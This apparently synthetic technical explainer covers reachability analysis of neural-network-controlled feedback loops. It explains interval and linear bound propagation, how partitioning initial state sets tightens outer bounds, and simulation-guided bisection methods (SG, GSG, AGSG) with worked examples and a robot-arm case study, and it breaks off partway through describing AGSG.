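# Simulation-guided partitioning of initial state sets for neural feedback loop reachability

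## Neural feedback loops, outer bounds and why splitting the initial set tightens them

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system whose control input is computed by a neural network from the system's state or from measurements of it. The control input helps determine the next state, from which the network computes the next control input. Robot arms, quadrotors and cars with adaptive cruise control are common test cases. Neural network controllers often perform well, but their designers have little idea of what they will do on untested inputs, and a small change in the input can change the output a great deal. Anyone who wants to use one to control a car therefore needs a safety argument that covers all the starting conditions at once.

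Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach from a given set of starting states, then compares it with the regions the system must reach or avoid. The computed set is nearly always larger than the true reachable set. If the starting set is large, the excess can make the comparison fail even when the system is safe. One remedy is to split the starting set and bound the states reachable from each piece separately, which gives a smaller total set but requires one computation per piece. Simulation-guided partitioning reduces the number of pieces by running sample trajectories to estimate where the system goes and splitting only where the computed bounds extend beyond the samples.

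### The loop and its reachable set

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write the loop in discrete time as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c + \omega_t, \qquad y_t = C^T x_t + \nu_t, \qquad u_t = \pi(y_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $y_t$ the measurement, $u_t$ the control input and $\pi$ the network. The matrices and the vector $c$ are known and may change with time. The noise terms $\omega_t$ and $\nu_t$ have unknown distributions but known bounds. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives a single closed-loop map, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. Other work, such as *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020), starts from a differential equation, and the network sets the control input at each sampling instant and holds it constant until the next. The definitions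 below carry over to that setting with little change.

Let $X_0$ be the initial set, which contains every state the system might start in. The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the system can be in at step $t$, so $R_0 = X_0$ and $R_{t+1} = f(R_t)$. A typical safety requirement is a reach-avoid property over $N$ steps, defined by a goal set $G$ and, for each step $t$, an avoid set $D_t$, such as the region an obstacle occupies. The property holds if $R_N \subseteq G$ and $R_t \cap D_t = \emptyset$ for every $t$ from 0 to $N$.

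Nobody can compute $R_t$ exactly for networks of useful size. Checking even a simple property of a small network is NP-complete, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours to answer one question about a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Testing many inputs doesn't prove a property either, because it can miss a violation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe such a miss in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They used a gradient-guided search with 200 steps and ten random restarts to look for the worst small change to an image of a handwritten eight, and the classifier still answered "eight". Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made it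 answer "two".

In practice, a verifier computes an outer bound $\bar R_t$, a set that contains all of $R_t$. If $\bar R_N \subseteq G$, then $R_N \subseteq G$, and if $\bar R_t$ misses $D_t$, so does $R_t$. A successful check on the outer bounds therefore proves the same property of the real loop. A failed check means that either the system is unsafe or the bound is too loose, but it doesn't show which. A verifier with loose bounds never certifies an unsafe system, but it may certify very few safe ones.

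### Two propagators: IBP and CROWN

*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. A propagator computes an outer bound on the network's outputs for a given set of inputs. A partitioner splits the input set into cells and runs the propagator on each one.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the fastest and loosest method. It encloses the values at each layer in a box, which it computes from the box at the previous layer. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns a box with centre $\mu$ and vector of half-widths $r$ into one with centre $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W| r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation functions (ReLU, which is $\max(0,y)$, tanh and the sigmoid) never decrease, so applying one to the two ends of each interval gives the new ends. Gowal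 and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

A network with two hidden neurons shows where IBP loses accuracy. The neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and the output is their sum, $|x|$. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the true output range is $[0,1]$. IBP bounds each neuron by $[0,1]$ and adds the intervals to get $[0,2]$. An output of 2 would require $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at the same time, but the bound includes it because interval arithmetic treats the neurons independently. Splitting the input interval at zero makes the bound exact. On $[0,1]$ the second neuron is always 0, so IBP returns $[0,1]$, and on $[-1,0]$ the first neuron is always 0, which gives the same bound.

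CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps track of the input for longer. If the value $y$ entering a ReLU neuron lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$ lies above the ReLU over that range, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it. CROWN replaces each neuron with these two lines, working backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it substitutes the upper line wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. This produces two linear functions of the input, one above the network and one below it. The maximum of a linear function $\Lambda x + \text{const}$ over a box with centre $x_0$ and half-width $\epsilon$ is $\Lambda x_0 + \epsilon \lVert\Lambda\rVert_1 + \text{const}$, where $\lVert\Lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

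On the $|x|$ network, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first neuron and $(-x+1)/2$ for the second. The terms in $x$ cancel, so the lines add up to 1. With slope 0 for both lower lines, the lower bound is 0, so CROWN returns the true range without splitting.

CROWN's bounds are not always this tight. At $y=0$ the upper line is $u|l|/(u+|l|)$ above the ReLU, or half a unit for the range $[-1,1]$, and these gaps accumulate in a deep network. The gap shrinks in proportion to the range and vanishes for a neuron whose input keeps one sign throughout the cell. Smaller cells therefore help CROWN too, though less than they help IBP. *OVERT* (2021), which presents a verification algorithm for neural control policies in nonlinear systems, similarly notes that a large input region may span many on-off patterns of the neurons.

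CROWN takes more computation than IBP but is still practical. Zhang and colleagues certify networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and Everett and colleagues give its running time as $O(m^2 n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons. The looseness of IBP depends on the network. When Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers against the IBP bound itself, the networks adapted until the bound became fairly tight. A controller trained without regard to the IBP bound will not have that property.

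### How fast the excess shrinks

For IBP there is a theorem on how quickly smaller cells help. Xiang and colleagues define the width $w$ of a box as its longest side. The excess width of a computed output box is its width minus the width of the true output set. For a network with $L$ layers, weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and activations that stretch distances by at most a factor $\xi$ (1 for ReLU and tanh), they prove that

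$$\text{excess width} \;\le\; \gamma \, w(\text{input box}), \qquad \gamma = \xi^L \, \lVert W_1\rVert \cdots \lVert W_L\rVert .$$

The proof is short. A linear layer multiplies the half-widths by $|W|$, so the longest side grows by at most the largest absolute row sum of $W$. The activation then stretches it by at most $\xi$. Going through all $L$ layers gives a computed box of width at most $\gamma w$. The excess width is the computed width minus something that is not negative, so it obeys the same limit. (The paper writes the matrix norm without saying which one it is. With width defined as the longest side, the largest absolute row sum is the norm that makes the argument work. With the more familiar spectral norm the inequality can fail, as the rotation example further down shows.)

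Since $\gamma$ is fixed for a given network, only the width $w$ of the input box can be reduced, and halving it halves the limit on the excess. Each computed box has width at most $\gamma w$ and contains at least one output the network can produce, so every point in the box lies within $\gamma w$ of a real output. If the input set is cut into cells of width $w/n$, every point in the combined bound lies within $\gamma w/n$ of the true set. With enough cells, even the crudest propagator gets arbitrarily close to the true set.

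The number of cells needed may be very large. The constant $\gamma$ is a product over layers, so a network with five layers and row sums of 10 has $\gamma = 100{,}000$, and cells would have to be a millionth of a unit wide for the theorem to guarantee an excess below 0.1. This guarantee is often pessimistic. The $|x|$ network has row sums of 1 and 2, so $\gamma = 2$. With an input width of 2, the theorem bounds the excess width by 4, but the actual excess was 1. The bound is also the same for all cells of a given size, wherever they lie in the input set.

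### Why the pieces still add up to a proof

Splitting the initial set preserves the guarantee, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the cells $C_1, \dots, C_k$ cover $X_0$, and let $\bar R_t(C_i)$ be an outer bound for the trajectories that start in $C_i$.

1. Any starting state $x_0$ in $X_0$ lies in some cell $C_i$, so the state it leads to at step $t$ lies in $R_t(C_i)$, which is a subset of $\bar R_t(C_i)$.
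2. Hence every reachable state lies in $\bar R_t(C_1) \cup \dots \cup \bar R_t(C_k)$, and this union is an outer bound on $R_t(X_0)$.

The argument requires only that the cells cover the initial set and that the propagator is sound on each cell. The cells may overlap, differ in size or have odd shapes. Soundness doesn't depend on how the partitioner chose them, so an algorithm can use random samples to guide the partitioning and still return a proven bound, even though the samples prove nothing by themselves. If the samples guide it poorly, the algorithm wastes time or returns a loose bound, but the bound is still sound.

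A reach-avoid check can also proceed cell by cell, since the union lies in the goal set, or misses the avoid set, exactly when every part does. The cells are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel, as *OVERT* points out. *OVERT* also reports that splitting tightened its reachable sets in preliminary trials, and it leaves a fuller study of the running time for later.

### A loop small enough to work by hand

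The scalar system $x' = x + u$ with controller $u = -0.5x$ has the closed loop $x' = 0.5x$. A neural network with no active nonlinearity could compute this controller. Starting from $X_0 = [-1,1]$, the true reachable set after one step is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

Suppose now that the analysis bounds the network first and then the dynamics, passing only intervals between the two. With one cell, $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5,0.5]$. Adding the intervals gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which is three times as wide as the true range. The upper bound 1.5 requires $x = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, but the controller outputs $u = -0.5$ when $x = 1$.

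With two cells, the right half has $x$ in $[0,1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5,0]$, which gives $[-0.5,1]$. The left half is the mirror image, so the union is $[-1,1]$. With four cells, the rightmost has $x$ in $[0.5,1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5,-0.25]$, which gives $[0,0.75]$, and the union of all four is $[-0.75,0.75]$. With $n$ equal cells, the union is $[-(0.5 + 1/n),\, 0.5 + 1/n]$. The overshoot is proportional to the cell width, consistent with the theorem.

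A difference of a few hundredths or tenths in the bound can decide whether verification succeeds. If the state must lie within $\pm 0.8$ after one step, the analysis of the same system fails with one or two cells and succeeds with four.

The bound gets much looser over several steps. A cell with centre $c$ and radius $r$ has a computed image with centre $0.5c$ and radius $1.5r$, although the true image has radius $0.5r$. The computed interval is the input to the next step, so after $t$ steps the computed radius has grown to $1.5^t r$, while the true one has shrunk to $0.5^t r$ as the loop contracts towards zero. For $n$ equal cells, with $r = 1/n$, the union of the computed intervals extends beyond the true reachable set by $(1.5^t - 0.5^t)/n$ on each side.

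| Steps | True reachable set | Bound from one cell | Equal cells for an excess of 0.01 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | 100 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | 200 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 | 757 |
| 10 | ±0.00098 | ±57.7 | 5,767 |
| 20 | ±0.00000095 | ±3,325 | 332,526 |

A problem with one state variable and a linear controller needs about 5,800 cells for ten steps, and each further step multiplies that number by about 1.5.

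### The wrapping effect

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses the term "wrapping effect" for this compounding of interval error around a closed loop. The overestimated set from one step is the starting set for the next, so the analysis must also bound the successors of states that the system never visits.

In interval arithmetic, the wrapping effect also has a narrower meaning, the error from enclosing a set in a box that does not match its shape. The scalar example cannot show this because its sets are intervals, which are already one-dimensional boxes. Consider a system in the plane that rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, starting from the square with corners at $(\pm1, \pm1)$. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width $\sqrt2$. An analysis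 that stores only boxes then rotates this larger box and encloses the result in a box of half-width 2. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box has half-width 16 and 256 times the area, even though each box was the smallest that could contain the previous one after rotation. This example also shows that the excess-width theorem fails under the spectral norm. A rotation has spectral norm 1, so the theorem would predict no growth, but the boxes grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per step, which is this rotation's largest absolute row sum.

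The two errors have different remedies. In the scalar loop, $x$ enters twice, once directly and once through $u$, and the error arises because the analysis treats the two appearances as independent. Keeping the control as a function of the state removes this error, so after substituting $u = -0.5x$, a single cell gives the exact answer. The closed-loop version of CROWN uses this idea. Everett and colleagues compared the two approaches over five steps of a simple system with two state variables, using one cell in each case. Bounding the network with CROWN and the dynamics separately gave an outer bound with about 650,000 times the area of the box around the sampled states. Bounding them together reduced the ratio to about 1,600.

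For the rotating square, substitution changes nothing, but a better shape helps. An octagon whose sides face the eight compass directions follows the square exactly. In experiments by Everett and colleagues, polytopes with more facets gave tighter sets, and running time rose linearly with the number of facets.

Splitting the initial set into smaller cells reduces both errors. The box around a small rotated square is larger than the square by the same factor as before, but the absolute excess shrinks with the square. After eight steps, a cell of radius 0.01 has a box of radius 0.16. But splitting does not change the growth factor per step, so a longer horizon eventually cancels the gain from a given number of cells.

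### The price of a uniform grid

The simplest partitioner cuts every axis into equal parts. With $n$ parts along each of $d$ axes there are $n^d$ cells, or $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_d$ if the number of parts varies by axis. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) applies this method to a network with two inputs. Ten parts per axis gave 100 output boxes, whose union contained all 5,000 random outputs. The union tightened visibly with 20, 30, 40 and finally 50 parts per axis, which makes 2,500 boxes. On another two-input network, requiring cells no wider than 0.01 led to $128^2 = 16{,}384$ cells, because the input square had sides of about 1.05 and each side had to be halved seven times to bring the width under 0.01.

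The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with dimension, so two dimensions are easy but higher dimensions are much harder. For the same accuracy after ten steps, two independent copies of the scalar loop need $5{,}767^2$ cells, about 33 million, and three copies need about 190 billion. The horizon and the dimension compound each other's effect, since a longer horizon raises $n$ and the dimension is the exponent of $n$.

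Measured running times also grow roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Everett and colleagues' closed-form analysis of a quadrotor with six state variables over two seconds of flight took 0.11 seconds for one cell, 0.43 for four and 1.74 for sixteen. At that rate, analysing the million cells produced by splitting each axis into ten parts would take about 30 hours on the same machine. Their analysis of a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables took about 25 seconds per run. Halving each of its axes once would produce $2^{270}$ cells, or about $2 \times 10^{81}$.

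Only the dimensions in which the initial state is uncertain need to be split, which makes the problem somewhat easier. Everett and colleagues (2020) recommend partitioning particularly for networks with few uncertain inputs, as in many control systems. Parallel hardware also helps, but only by a constant factor.

A grid also puts most of its cells where further splitting does not tighten the bound. In the first step of the scalar loop with four cells, the two inner cells have images $[-0.25, 0.5]$ and $[-0.5, 0.25]$. Both lie inside the true reachable set $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so splitting them further cannot improve the overall bound. Only the two outer cells make the bound larger than that set. Reducing the excess to 0.01 takes 100 equal cells, but 13 unequal ones are enough: one covering $[-0.34, 0.34]$ and six on each side that narrow towards the end of the interval, with edges at $\pm 0.68$,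 $\pm 0.85$, $\pm 0.935$, $\pm 0.9775$, $\pm 0.99875$ and $\pm 1$.

A non-uniform partition does not always save so many cells. After ten steps the true set has shrunk to about $\pm 0.001$, and the computed image of every cell is far wider than that unless the cell is tiny. To keep the excess at 0.01, every cell in $[-1,1]$ must have a radius of at most 0.00019, so even the best partition needs more than 5,200 cells, compared with the grid's 5,767. When the propagator is this loose over this many steps, nearly all the cells matter equally, so choosing which ones to split cannot save much.

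How much a partitioner can gain over a grid thus depends on whether a few cells or all of them cause the excess. This is easy to see in the scalar loop, where the true reachable set is known. The true set is not known for a real network, so the partitioner must use something it can compute to select the cells worth splitting.

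## A learned robot arm model: simulation-guided bisection against a uniform grid

Running a network on a thousand inputs takes little compute, and every output it produces is certainly reachable. Xiang and colleagues used both facts in their 2020 partitioner, SG. They tried it first on a learned model of a robot arm, for which they already had results from a uniform grid. The arm network has no feedback loop around it, so SG splits the set of network inputs, and the task is to bound the outputs.

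### The arm and the grid method of 2017

The network predicts the position $(x, y)$ of the end of a two-joint robot arm from the joint angles $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, using one hidden layer of five tanh neurons. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, trained it on angles between $5\pi/12$ and $7\pi/12$, the arm's normal working zone. Because the arm occasionally leaves that zone, the safety requirement is that the predicted position satisfy $-14 \le x \le 3$ and $1 \le y \le 17$ for every input in the larger square $[\pi/3, 2\pi/3]^2$. Three quarters of this square contain no training data.

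The 2017 method covers the square with equal cells and runs the network once at the centre of each. It then bounds how far any other input in the cell can move the output from the simulated one, which the paper calls the maximum sensitivity. It calculates this bound layer by layer, starting from the cell's radius $\delta$. At each layer, it finds the largest possible change in any neuron and uses that number as the radius for every neuron when calculating the next layer. The result is a box with equal sides around the simulated output. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron, so its box always lies inside this one.

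The verifier built on these boxes returns "unsafe" if a simulated output breaks the requirement, "safe" if all the boxes meet it, and "uncertain" otherwise. With $\delta = 0.05$, which takes 121 cells (11 per side), it returned "uncertain" for the arm. The researchers then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe output, but they note that this is not enough to call the network safe. With $\delta = 0.02$, or about 729 cells, the method proved it safe.

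### The Moore-Skelboe algorithm

Every cell in a grid takes the same amount of computation. To avoid that, Xiang and colleagues drew on the Moore-Skelboe algorithm, which uses interval arithmetic to find the global minimum of a function $f$ over a box. (They cite a 1974 paper by Skelboe.) Van Emden and Moa describe the basic version in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*.

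1. Keep a list of boxes that together cover the domain. For each box $B$, interval arithmetic gives an interval that contains every value of $f$ on $B$. Sort the list by the lower ends of these intervals.
2. Look at the first box. If its interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide, stop and return that interval.
3. Otherwise remove the box, split it, insert the pieces in their proper places and go back to step 2.

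The returned interval contains the global minimum of $f$. The minimum occurs in some box on the list, and the first box has the smallest lower bound on $f$, so the minimum cannot lie below the interval. It cannot lie above the interval either, because $f$ takes values inside the interval on the first box. Boxes where $f$ is large have high lower bounds, so they stay near the back of the list and the algorithm tends not to split them.

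Van Emden and Moa also describe an improvement due to Ichida and Fujii. Let $U$ be the smallest upper end on the list. A box whose lower end exceeds $U$ cannot contain the minimum, so the algorithm can delete it. The value of $f$ at any single point can replace $U$, and a point inside a box usually gives a lower value than the upper end of the box's interval. A rigorous search can therefore use a few ordinary evaluations of $f$ to decide which boxes to ignore. Caprani, Godthaab and Madsen (1993), in *Use of a Real-Valued Local Minimum in Parallel Interval Global Optimization*, combined ordinary and interval computation in another way, by running a standard optimiser first and starting the interval calculation around the point it found.

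SG keeps the cover, the bisection and the comparison of boxes with point evaluations from the Moore-Skelboe algorithm. A network with $m$ outputs has $2m$ extremes, a minimum and a maximum for each output. SG searches for all of them at once, so it replaces the single number $U$ with a box, the sampled hull. SG also drops the rule of always splitting the first box on a sorted list. Everett and colleagues later restored this rule in a greedy version of SG and tried it on the same arm. SG stops when the input cells are narrow enough, whereas the Moore-Skelboe algorithm stops when the output interval is narrow enough.

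### SG step by step

1. Run the network on $N$ inputs, chosen at random or on a grid, and compute the sampled hull $[u_{\text{sim}}]$, a box that contains all $N$ outputs.
2. Enclose the input set in a box, compute its outer bound with IBP, and put the box and its bound on a waiting list $M$.
3. Remove a cell from $M$. If its outer bound lies inside $[u_{\text{sim}}]$, accept the cell, which means keeping its bound for the final result and never splitting it again.
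4. If the bound is not inside the hull, measure the cell's longest side. If that exceeds the tolerance $\varepsilon$, bisect the cell, compute a bound for each half with IBP, put both halves on $M$ and return to step 3.
5. If the cell's longest side is already at or below $\varepsilon$, stop. Return the union of the bounds of all accepted and waiting cells.

The paper's text describes step 3 as checking whether the outer bound and the interval hull of the simulations have an empty intersection, but the listing checks whether the hull contains the bound. The two checks agree if the intersection is taken with the region outside the hull. Read literally, the check in the text would split the cells in the middle of the hull, which need splitting least.

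Accepting a cell in step 3 does not loosen the output range, because every sampled output is a real output. If a cell's bound lies inside the hull, the samples already include outputs at least as low and at least as high in each coordinate as any the cell can produce. Splitting the cell further would bound its own outputs more tightly but could not change any of the $2m$ extremes. When SG stops, the true output range contains the smallest box around the samples and lies inside the returned range. The gap between that box and the returned range is therefore an upper limit on the excess, and it can be computed without knowing the true set.

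### 397 cells against 16,384

Xiang and colleagues ran both methods on the arm with a tolerance of 0.01, using 1,000 simulations for SG. At this tolerance the grid has 128 cells per side.

| Method | Cells | Time | Time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 16,384 | 4.4254 s | 0.27 ms |
| SG | 397 | 0.1423 s | 0.36 ms |

Both methods found the same output range, with $x$ between $-12.0258$ and $1.1173$ and $y$ between $2.8432$ and $14.8902$, which is entirely inside the safe region. SG used 2.4% as many cells as the grid and 3.2% as much time. It is a little slower per cell because it also computes bounds for cells it later splits. To end with 397 cells, it must make 396 bisections and compute 793 bounds, on top of the 1,000 simulations.

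The paper labels the baseline as the 2017 method, but both runs probably used IBP. The sensitivity bound is generally looser than IBP, so the two would be unlikely to match to four decimal places at all four ends of the range, as the reported results do. If both runs used IBP, the comparison isolates the effect of the partitioner, as it should.

"The same output range" means the same smallest box around all the output boxes, but the unions of boxes inside it differ. The grid's 16,384 small boxes follow the outline of the true output set closely, while SG leaves some large boxes that may extend past the outline as long as they stay inside the sampled hull. If an obstacle were in a corner of the range that the arm never reaches, the grid might rule out a collision where SG could not. The difference doesn't affect the safety check here because the arm's safe region is itself a box.

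Proving the arm safe also takes much less accuracy than this. The computed range is at least 1.8 units inside the safe region's limits on every side, and the 2017 method proved safety with about 729 cells and a looser propagator. The 41-fold reduction in cells therefore applies to computing the range to the grid's accuracy. A partitioner that only had to prove safety could stop as soon as every bound lay inside the safe region. *IGNNV*, the MATLAB tool that Xiang and colleagues released with the 2020 paper, can guide splitting by the specification as well as by simulations.

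### Why most cells can stay large

Suppose the outer bound of a cell of width $w$ extends past the cell's true outputs by roughly $\kappa w$, where $\kappa$ depends on the network. The theorem on excess width guarantees a bound of this form. The cell can then fail the containment test only if some of its outputs lie outside the hull or within about $\kappa w$ of its edge. The number of cells that fail depends on where in the input square the network's outputs are most extreme.

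The best case for SG is an extreme at a corner of the square, with the output changing at a steady rate in both directions. The inputs whose outputs come within $\kappa w$ of the extreme then form a patch with sides proportional to $w$, so the patch holds about the same number of cells of width $w$ for any $w$. Halving the tolerance therefore adds a fixed number of cells to SG's partition but quadruples the number in the grid.

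An extreme at a smooth peak inside the square requires more cells. Near the peak, the output falls off with the square of the distance, so the patch has a radius proportional to $\sqrt{w}$ and an area proportional to $w$. Each cell has area $w^2$, so the number of cells that fail is proportional to $1/w$. Halving the tolerance therefore doubles SG's count, while it quadruples the uniform grid's. SG saves few cells when the output stays close to its extreme over much of the input set, because most cells then fail the test until they are very small.

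The arm seems to be one of the more favorable cases for SG. Going from one cell to cells less than 0.01 wide takes 14 rounds of bisection, seven for each axis, and SG's 396 bisections average 28 per round. A uniform grid built the same way doubles the number of bisections every round and needs 8,192 in the last one. The paper's figure shows small cells where the outputs come close to the edge of the hull and large cells elsewhere.

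The samples also affect the cell count, because the hull falls short of the true range. A cell containing an input whose output lies outside the hull fails the test however narrow it is, so SG splits all such regions down to the tolerance. If the samples are independent and random, the value of $x$ for one more sample after the first $N$ is equally likely to hold any rank among the $N+1$, so it exceeds the previous maximum with probability $1/(N+1)$. The same probability applies to the minimum of $x$ and to both extremes of $y$. The expected share of the input square with outputs outside the hull is therefore at most $4/(N+1)$.

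| Random samples | Inputs beyond the hull, at most | Cells of the final width that fill this area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 5,958 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 649 |
| 1,000 | 0.40% | 65 |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 7 |

These figures are rough, because a cell only partly inside the region fails too, but they still suggest that 1,000 samples was a sensible choice. Each extra cell requires two IBP bounds, which take about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network by Gowal and colleagues' estimate. Raising the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 adds 900 runs but saves about 580 cells, or some 2,300 runs. Raising it again to 10,000 would add another 9,000 runs and save fewer than 60 cells.

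### What the samples cannot change

The soundness proof doesn't involve the samples, so SG stays sound even with an arbitrary box in place of the sampled hull. If the box is a single point, every cell whose bound has any width fails the containment test, and SG splits everything down to the tolerance. On the arm, it would end with the grid's 16,384 cells after computing 32,767 bounds, about twice as many as the grid computes. If the box is large enough, SG accepts the whole input set at once and returns the IBP bound for one cell. Both results contain every reachable output, though the second is loose. The listing requires only a box that contains the samples, not necessarily the smallest one.

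Soundness requires that the cells whose bounds SG returns cover the whole input set. A programmer can check this by tracking three groups of cells: the accepted cells, the waiting cells in $M$, and the cell just removed from $M$ for examination. Together they must always cover the input set. They do at the start, when $M$ holds the whole set. Accepting a cell moves it from one group to another, and bisecting it replaces it with two halves that cover the same inputs, so coverage can only be lost when the loop exits. The final result includes only the accepted and waiting cells, so the cell under examination must belong to one of those two groups when the loop ends.

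### The last cell in the printed listings

The printed SG algorithm removes a cell from $M$ and breaks out of the loop if the cell's bound extends beyond the hull and the cell is too narrow to split. It then returns the union over the accepted cells and $M$, so the result omits the removed cell. The 2020 preprint and the journal version share this order of steps.

The result can be wrong even for a very small network. Suppose the network computes $0.5x$ on $[-1,1]$, where IBP is exact and the true output range is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Suppose also that the samples give the hull $[-0.48, 0.45]$ and the tolerance is 1.

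1. The whole interval has the bound $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is not inside the hull. Its width is 2, so SG bisects it.
2. SG removes $[-1, 0]$ from $M$. The bound is $[-0.5, 0]$, which extends past the hull by 0.02. The width is 1, which does not exceed the tolerance, so the loop ends.
3. Only $[0,1]$ is left in $M$, and the listing returns $[0, 0.5]$.

Half of the reachable outputs are missing, including the sample at $-0.48$. A verifier using this result would certify that the output never falls below $-0.1$, although it does for almost half of the inputs.

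The listing for GSG, the greedy version by Everett and colleagues, has the same gap, with possibly worse consequences. GSG always removes the cell with the largest overshoot, so the lost cell is the one that sets the outer edge of the bound. That cell can also be large, because GSG may stop on a time limit or a number of propagator calls. If the limit has already passed on the first iteration, the listing removes the entire input set and returns the empty set. Reading the selection step as a lookup that leaves the cell in $M$ does not help, because bisection would then leave the parent cell in $M$ beside its halves, and the loop would keep picking the parent forever.

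In their prose, Everett and colleagues describe the final result of SG differently, as the box around both the remaining cells and the sampled hull. Including the hull reduces the error, but in the example the result becomes $[-0.48, 0.5]$, which still misses the outputs between $-0.5$ and $-0.48$.

A one-line fix adds the removed cell's bound to the result before the loop ends. The Moore-Skelboe algorithm does not have this problem because it checks the first box while the box is still on the list and removes it only to split it.

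The exit can also loosen the bound. The SG listing stops at the first narrow cell that fails the containment test, and it doesn't fix the order in which cells leave $M$. Everett and colleagues describe $M$ as a stack, so the most recently added cell leaves first, and SG follows one branch of the partition down to the tolerance and stops there. In the scalar loop of the previous section, with a hull of $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and a tolerance of 0.1, it would refine the right-hand end of $[-1, 1]$ and leave the left half as a single cell. The lower end of the bound would stay at $-1$, whereas cells of that final width give about $-0.53$. Removing the oldest cell first avoids this, because SG then handles all the wide cells before any narrow one, and every cell still waiting at the exit is already within the tolerance.

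The arm results suggest that the run either took the oldest cell first or continued after the first narrow failure. SG matched the grid's range to four decimals, which it could hardly have done with large cells left near the other extremes.

We can't tell from the results whether the run lost a cell. The lost cell would cover only 1/16,384 of the input square, and its neighbours' output boxes would probably overlap most of its own. Xiang and colleagues checked that 5,000 random outputs all lay inside the computed boxes, but 5,000 random inputs would miss a cell of that size about 74% of the time. The mistake may also be only in the printed listing and not in the code that was run. The same SG listing stores each cell as an input box followed by its output box but later adds the halves in the opposite order, which suggests that it wasn't copied from working code.

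## Random networks: refining the cell with the largest overshoot first

SG's containment test finds the cells that still need splitting, but it doesn't determine which to split first. The order hardly matters if the algorithm has time to split them all down to the tolerance, but it matters a great deal under a limit such as two seconds or 100 propagator calls, because the cells the algorithm hasn't reached keep their loose bounds. In 2020 Everett and colleagues proposed two versions of SG for use under such limits, GSG and AGSG, and tested them mostly on networks with random weights and no feedback loop.

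Their framework adds a third module, the analyzer, above the partitioner and the propagator. The analyzer sets the shape of the output bound and the stopping condition, which can be a time limit, a number of propagator calls or a minimum improvement per step. Any partitioner can run with any propagator, so the experiments can vary one while holding the other fixed.

### GSG

1. Start as SG does, with a sampled hull and the whole input set on the waiting list $M$.
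2. Measure the overshoot of every cell in $M$, and take the cell with the largest.
3. Bisect it, compute a bound for each half, and put both halves on $M$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then return the shape that encloses the bounds of all the cells and the sampled hull.

The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) presents step 2 as the only change from SG. Since GSG changes only the order in which cells are processed, the soundness argument from coverage still holds, as long as the cell being examined when the algorithm stops is included in the result.

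The cell with the largest overshoot always sets one side of the bound, and that side cannot tighten until the cell is split. Splitting a cell that sets no side does not tighten the bound. When only the minimum of a single-output network is needed, the cell with the largest overshoot is the one whose output interval has the smallest lower endpoint, so GSG chooses the same cells as the Moore-Skelboe algorithm.

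The scalar loop $x' = x + u$ with $u = -0.5x$, analysed with intervals as before, shows the effect of refinement order. Suppose the sampled hull is exactly $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The first bisection of $[-1,1]$ leaves two halves that each overshoot by 0.5. GSG splits the right half. The bound for the inner piece $[0,0.5]$ is $[-0.25,0.5]$, which fits inside the hull, while the outer piece $[0.5,1]$ overshoots by 0.25. The left half now has the largest overshoot, so GSG splits it next and then alternates between the two ends. After 13 bisections it has 14 cells and an overshoot of 0.008 on each side. A uniform grid needs 128 cells for the same overshoot. If SG always took the newest cell first, it would still overshoot by 0.5 at one end.

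### AGSG and its restriction to two inputs

GSG can find the regions that can stay large, such as the middle of the scalar loop's interval, only by bisecting. The edges of its cells therefore fall at halves, quarters and eighths of the input range. AGSG tries to find the large cell directly, before any bisection.

1. Compute the sampled hull as before.
2. Find the input whose output lies in the middle of the simulated outputs. This single point is the starting cell.
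3. Expand the cell by a fixed step, call the propagator on it, and keep expanding as long as the bound stays inside the sampled hull.
4. Cut the rest of the input set into boxes. With two inputs there are at most four, one on each side of the expanded cell.
5. Run GSG with those boxes as its first waiting list, and merge its result with the bound of the expanded cell.

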